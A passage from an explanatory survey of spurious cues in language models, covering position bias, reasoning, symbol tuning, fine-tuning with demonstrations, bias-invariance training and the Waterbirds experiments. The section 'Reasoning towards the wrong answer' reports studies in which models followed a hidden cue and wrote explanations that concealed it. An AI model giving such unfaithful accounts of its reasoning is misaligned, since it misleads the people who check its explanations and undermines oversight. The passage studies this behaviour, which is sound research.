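They also conclude that larger models are much less biased. That holds when Qwen3-1.7B is compared with the larger models, but does not hold much among the larger models themselves. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B on both direct prompts, and Qwen3-32B had the smallest average gap over the four prompts.

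The earlier formula for a shifted threshold suggests that reasoning would help by strengthening the evidence for the correct answer, even if the model's bias remained. Suppose the correct option is B, the letter A gets a constant push of 1 in log-odds, and a quick reading of the question favours B by 0.8. The model then answers A. If several lines of working raise the evidence for B to 4, the model answers B despite the same push towards A.

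In languages other than English, reasoning often failed to outweigh the cue. When the models reasoned without examples, the gap was 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic, 27.5 for Qwen3-30B in Japanese and 20.8 for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. In English, it was about 3 points for each of these models. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

Li and colleagues go further, calling thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before every answer, nearly immune to position bias. Their evidence comes from two models by one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking reduced the bias in V3.2. V4 showed little bias even without thinking, and its accuracy was lower with thinking on, perhaps because it overthought easy questions. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the study measured bias the models already had, not bias they might pick up from examples.

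In a second task, the models received 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and the position of that document varied. Thinking again made accuracy depend less on position. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking on. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 18. They could not explain the other 22. So in about two thirds of these cases, thinking seems to have helped by making the model compare the documents.

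### Reasoning towards the wrong answer

Reasoning is less of a safeguard when the cue also affects the reasoning. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by reordering the options in few-shot prompts with worked reasoning so that the correct answer to every demonstration was (A). Each demonstration therefore fitted two rules, "work out the answer" and "say (A)".

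On a set of 13 difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 both shifted towards (A) and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. The study also tested a second cue, in which the user suggests an answer. Across the two cues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that a cue had favoured, and only one explanation mentioned the cue.

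In the formula, *e* is no longer independent evidence, because the model has argued for the letter it already favoured. A reader who checks the explanation would see an argument about the question and have no reason to suspect that the order of the options influenced the answer.

Later reasoning models follow cues too, but they disclose them more often. Chua and Evans, whose black-square experiment was described earlier, also told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When this changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The reasoning models disclosed the influence of the black squares less often, which, like Turpin and colleagues' (A), are a pattern in the demonstrations. A model has to notice such a pattern across examples and may never have put it into words, whereas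 a statement about a professor is easy to mention.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely on a cue it would have ignored in a short answer. In one task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, models predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study time is the best predictor. Without demonstrations, some models started by assuming this but gave more weight to sleep and stress as they reasoned for longer, and their predictions got worse. The paper also reports that irrelevant details in simple counting questions distracted Claude models more as they reasoned for longer.

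Demonstrations largely corrected the grade predictions, since the real students' grades showed which feature mattered and were inconsistent with the theory that sleep matters most. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the demonstrations caused the error because their answers were all (A), which did not rule out a rule of always answering (A).

### Training on arbitrary labels

Further training can change which evidence a model uses before it writes anything. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* removes two sources of help from the training prompts, the instruction and the meaning of the label words. The procedure is as follows:

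1. Take one of 22 public classification datasets and draw between two and ten demonstrations per class.
2. Replace each class's label with a random symbol from a pool of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and unrelated words.
3. Put everything into a randomly chosen format, with no description of the task.
4. Train the model to give the right symbol for the query.

The model cannot guess the task from the labels, and a symbol that meant "positive" in one prompt may mean something else in the next. The model can therefore infer the task only from how inputs are paired with labels, so the training rewards task learning and makes task recognition insufficient.

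The researchers started from Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned model that had lost the ability to follow flipped labels, and tested it on 11 datasets that neither round of training had included. The prompts had four demonstrations per class. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would give 42.4%.

| Model | Instruction and ordinary labels | Instruction and arbitrary labels | Arbitrary labels only |
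|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The gains are large when the model has to infer the task from the demonstrations. But the 8-billion-parameter model also lost more than 6 points on ordinary prompts, a tradeoff the two larger models avoided. The paper suggests that tuning a small model this way can override its prior knowledge.

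The flipped-label test reversed the labels in both the demonstrations and the test items, so a model scored well by following the demonstrations. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, although the training had contained no flipped labels. But the models had started far below chance, and afterwards they were on average not significantly better than guessing, though they clearly beat chance on some datasets. A model whose accuracy rises from about 16% to 50% no longer consistently follows the ordinary meaning of the labels, but it has not reliably adopted the reversed meaning. "Restored" is accurate in the sense that the tuned models did as well as PaLM before instruction tuning, or better.

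The training was short. A thousand steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPUv4 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. The full training runs took roughly 70 and 3,100 chip-hours, respectively.

### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain demonstrations

Symbol tuning is meant to improve a model on tasks it was not trained on, but a user who cares about one task can train on that task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* combines this kind of fine-tuning with in-context learning. Each training item is a complete few-shot prompt built from the user's own examples, rather than the single input and answer used in ordinary fine-tuning. The model also gets demonstrations when it is used.

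The paper compares the combination with its two parts on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using Google's Gemma-2 models.

| Method and labelled examples | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, 30 | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning only, 30 | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Both, 30 | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| Demonstrations only, about 150 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
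| Fine-tuning only, about 150 | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both, about 150 | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

In-context learning alone did not improve with the extra 120 examples. The smallest model using both methods and 150 examples beat the largest model using only demonstrations. The first demonstration added to the training prompts gave most of the benefit, and adding more than about five did not help further.

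With so few examples, it is hard to spare any for choosing the training settings. The paper therefore uses each example twice, first as a test and then as training data, and compares settings by their average loss along the way:

average loss = (1/N) Σᵢ loss(prediction for example i, after training on examples 1 to i − 1)

The method needs a separate training run for every task, and the researchers tried 15 combinations of learning rate and training length for each. Using one setting for all tasks would have lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 points and the 9-billion-parameter model's by 1 point. Training slightly reduced the quality of translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English.

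Fine-tuning with demonstrations did especially well on the task with "Yes" and "No" exchanged, where demonstrations alone had failed badly. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to do better, but this was because its models were closer to guessing. The models that used demonstrations were solving the puzzle and giving the unflipped answer, which put them well below chance. Stating at the top of the prompt that all answers were reversed improved both kinds of fine-tuning considerably.

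None of this protects a model from a cue in the user's own data, because the training prompts and the demonstrations would both contain it. The length bias that Schoch and Ji created by fine-tuning is one such cue.

### Training across different wordings

A developer who knows that a feature shouldn't matter can vary it during training. Sadrieh does this for the wording of a prompt. The usual method is to train on several paraphrases of each question in the hope that the model learns what they have in common. For each paraphrase, training computes a gradient, which determines how to adjust every weight. Sadrieh found that these gradients partly conflict. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, at least two paraphrases had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the adjustment.

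One of the two proposed remedies, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each paraphrase and set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with that sign and ignore the rest.

Suppose three paraphrases would change one weight by 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5. An ordinary average would move the weight by only 0.07. The changes sum to 0.2, which is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive changes and moves the weight by 0.35. The other remedy, Prompt-DARE, drops random entries in the first step instead of the smallest ones.

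Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. The main measure is the variance of a question's score across wordings, averaged over questions the model can answer in at least one wording. Merging the gradients nearly halved this variance, to about 0.06, on the two small models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a variance of 0.06 corresponds to failing on about one wording in sixteen. Accuracy fell somewhat for the Llama model and rose for the Qwen model.

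The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. He suspects that gradients for the added weights do not align well enough to merge one weight at a time. Size and training method changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which was responsible. The larger models were already steadier under every method, with variances below 0.03 for the best ones.

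Merging helped little with wordings that work badly for nearly every question. Across the study, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score. For accuracy alone, the simplest method, randomly shuffling all the paraphrases into the training data, was the best on three of the four models.

The merging methods must store a gradient for every paraphrase, so a question with ten wordings needs ten times the usual gradient memory. Sadrieh spread this memory over several processors. A training run took six to ten hours, using one H100 processor for a small model and four for a large one.

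### Training for the same quality of answer

Averaging over wordings assumes that all wordings should get the same answer. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, study the gender or race of the person in the question, a cue that should matter in some prompts but not in others. Counterfactual invariance means that the response would be equivalent if only that detail were different.

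They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in this detail, such as the same question about saving money from "a white person" and "a black person". They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning both versions should get the same substance and tone. Another 379 were "dependent", because the correct answer changes, as when someone asks for notable female or male film-makers. For the remaining 466, it was acceptable to treat the two versions the same or differently.

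A standard training method makes the problem worse. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a second model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scoring model was also biased. It scored the same response about 0.24 points higher when the prompt presented the person as white or male. This difference doesn't affect training, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored slightly higher (by 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender) when paired with the prompt they were written for. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to the person's identity, even when it was irrelevant.

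The simplest correction penalises any difference between the average scores of the two versions, μ and μ′:

penalty = ½ (μ − μ′)²

However, scores under different prompts have no common scale, so a gap between them may not reflect any difference in the responses. The best-performing method replaces the gendered or racial words in one set of responses and scores both sets under the same prompt. Suppose the responses written for a woman average 6.0 under her prompt, while those written for a man, with the pronouns changed, average 5.2. Both averages are on the same scale, so the 0.8 gap reflects a difference in the advice. The penalty from this prompt is 0.32, and the man's prompt adds a second penalty.

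Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on text with no references to people, then trained it further. Plain GRPO made the model more helpful but also more biased. All the corrections kept most of the helpfulness and slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. With the simpler penalty, the model's yes-or-no decisions about people were far more biased after this further training than before it.

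Another of their methods made the model's next-word probabilities similar under the two prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answer options and clearly worse in free text, where the responses started alike and then drifted apart. That is a warning for the research on spurious cues, which relies heavily on single-label answers. (The free-text scores are themselves noisy. Three language models judged the responses, and they agreed only modestly once chance agreement was taken out.)

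### Learning from demonstrations while ignoring a cue

The training methods so far do not test whether a model can disregard a cue that the demonstrations themselves support. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained an 80-million-parameter transformer to disregard such cues. The main experiments use no text. Each demonstration consists of a photograph, which an existing vision model converts into 768 numbers, followed by its label.

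Their main dataset, Waterbirds, has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is a spurious cue. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, of which waterbirds over land and landbirds over water are rare. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, because a model that relies on the background will fail on the rare ones.

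GroupDRO, the standard remedy in ordinary training, works on the same idea. It needs to know every training example's group, and it looks for the weights θ that make the loss in the worst-off group as small as possible:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss in g) ]

During training, GroupDRO repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group the model performs worst on. A rule based on background works for the common groups but fails on the rare ones, so this weighting pushes the model away from that rule.

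When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained their transformer on prompts in the obvious way, it ignored the demonstrations. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four of them and 84.8% with 512, because the task never changed and the model could store the solution in its weights. They made two changes:

- **Scrambled features.** They shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently for every prompt. The rule for telling the birds apart then looked new each time, and the model had to take it from the demonstrations.
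- **Balanced queries.** The background agreed with the label in 90% of the demonstrations but only half of the queries. A model that learned the background rule from the examples would then be wrong on half of the queries, and training would correct it.

With both changes and 512 demonstrations, worst-group accuracy reached 92.0%. GroupDRO scored 92.4% when trained on the whole dataset, but the transformer beat it at almost every prompt length when both had the same examples. Scrambling alone gave 92.6%, so the balanced queries added nothing here. The vision model's numbers carry much more information about the bird than about the background, which makes this cue easy to ignore. In a harder version, where the researchers added a strong background signal to the numbers, the balanced queries made a large difference and the transformer beat every conventional method they tried. The approach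 also worked on a sentence-inference task in which words like "never" were the cue.

Despite these scores, the transformer had learned only to discard one particular background signal, not to work out from the examples which feature to discard. It did treat the labels as symbols, since swapping the two bird labels lowered its score by only about 2 points overall and 5 in the worst group. But when the model trained on ordinary Waterbirds was tested on the version with the stronger background signal, it scored 100% on the common groups and 0% on the rare ones. It also could not learn to classify by background, scoring 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group when the demonstrations were labelled that way. Even when bird and background were unrelated in the prompt, it reached only 58.5%.

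Training on more varied cues helped. Harutyunyan and colleagues used photographs of 191 kinds of plants and animals to generate 4 million prompts, each asking the model to tell two kinds apart. For each prompt, they chose a random set of features and, in a minority of the examples in each class, replaced those features with ones from the other class. The cue was different each time, and the only rule that worked throughout was not to rely on features that pointed to the wrong class in the minority examples.

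The resulting model handled kinds it had never seen, and did at least as well as the conventional methods once a prompt had 32 examples. It also beat those methods on Waterbirds without having trained on it, but failed completely on the harder version of Waterbirds. As the researchers increased the background signal, performance held until the signal was about 40% as strong as the rest of the image's features. All the training cues had come from the same swapping procedure, which may be why the model failed on a different and stronger kind of cue.

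A training run took 12 to 18 hours on a single A100 processor. In practice, annotation would cost more, since someone has to record the spurious feature for every training example. Synthetic tasks avoid this because the program that creates the cue can also record where it is.

### Ignoring a cue and obeying an unusual example

A model that relies less on demonstrations will resist accidental patterns, but it may also fail to follow patterns the user intends. The margin from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* has two parts, *P* for the meaning of the label words and *R* for the influence of the demonstrations. They show how one kind of training can help a model follow intended patterns but make it more vulnerable to accidental ones. The margin is *R* − *P* with flipped labels and *P* + (1 − 2*c*)*R* with a planted cue on the wrong class, where *c* is the share of *R* that follows the cue.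 In both cases, a positive margin means success. The table starts from the values for Qwen3-4B, assumes a strong cue (*c* = 0.8), and shows three invented outcomes of further training.

| Effect of training | Flipped labels | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Halves *P* | 1.61 | −0.46 |
| Halves *R* | −1.09 | 1.66 |
| Halves *P* and lowers *c* to 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.26 |

Reducing the influence of the labels' meaning makes the model better at following reversed labels but easier to mislead with a planted word. Reducing the influence of the demonstrations does the opposite. Only a lower *c*, which means using the demonstrations for their content, makes the model harder to mislead without making it worse at following reversed labels.

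Symbol tuning may well act like the second row. It trains a model to rely on the pairing of inputs and labels, but the procedure does not deliberately separate the content of an input from accidental features that accompany it. The published gains on flipped labels are therefore not evidence that a symbol-tuned model would pass an anti-shortcut test. The balanced queries in the Waterbirds experiments do target *c*, because they penalise the model for carrying the cue over from the demonstrations. The two methods could be combined in a training set with arbitrary labels, varied cues and queries in which the cues no longer predict the label. This would reward both learning labels from the demonstrations and ignoring the cues.

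Gupta and colleagues ran into the same conflict with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. This training made their models follow cues less, but did not teach them to distinguish cues worth following from those they should ignore.

Demir and colleagues tried to teach that distinction by penalising differences only on the invariant pairs and training on the dependent ones in the usual way. The quality of the dependent answers did not fall, as it had under plain GRPO. But bias in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did without the correction. The method that had done best at invariance was less accurate than plain GRPO on questions where the right answer depends on the group.

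Such training also requires someone to decide in advance which differences are relevant. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts on rules for deciding this, then had a language model apply them. They describe the resulting labels as contestable. For 18% of the pairs, the rules did not settle whether the person's gender or race should change the answer.
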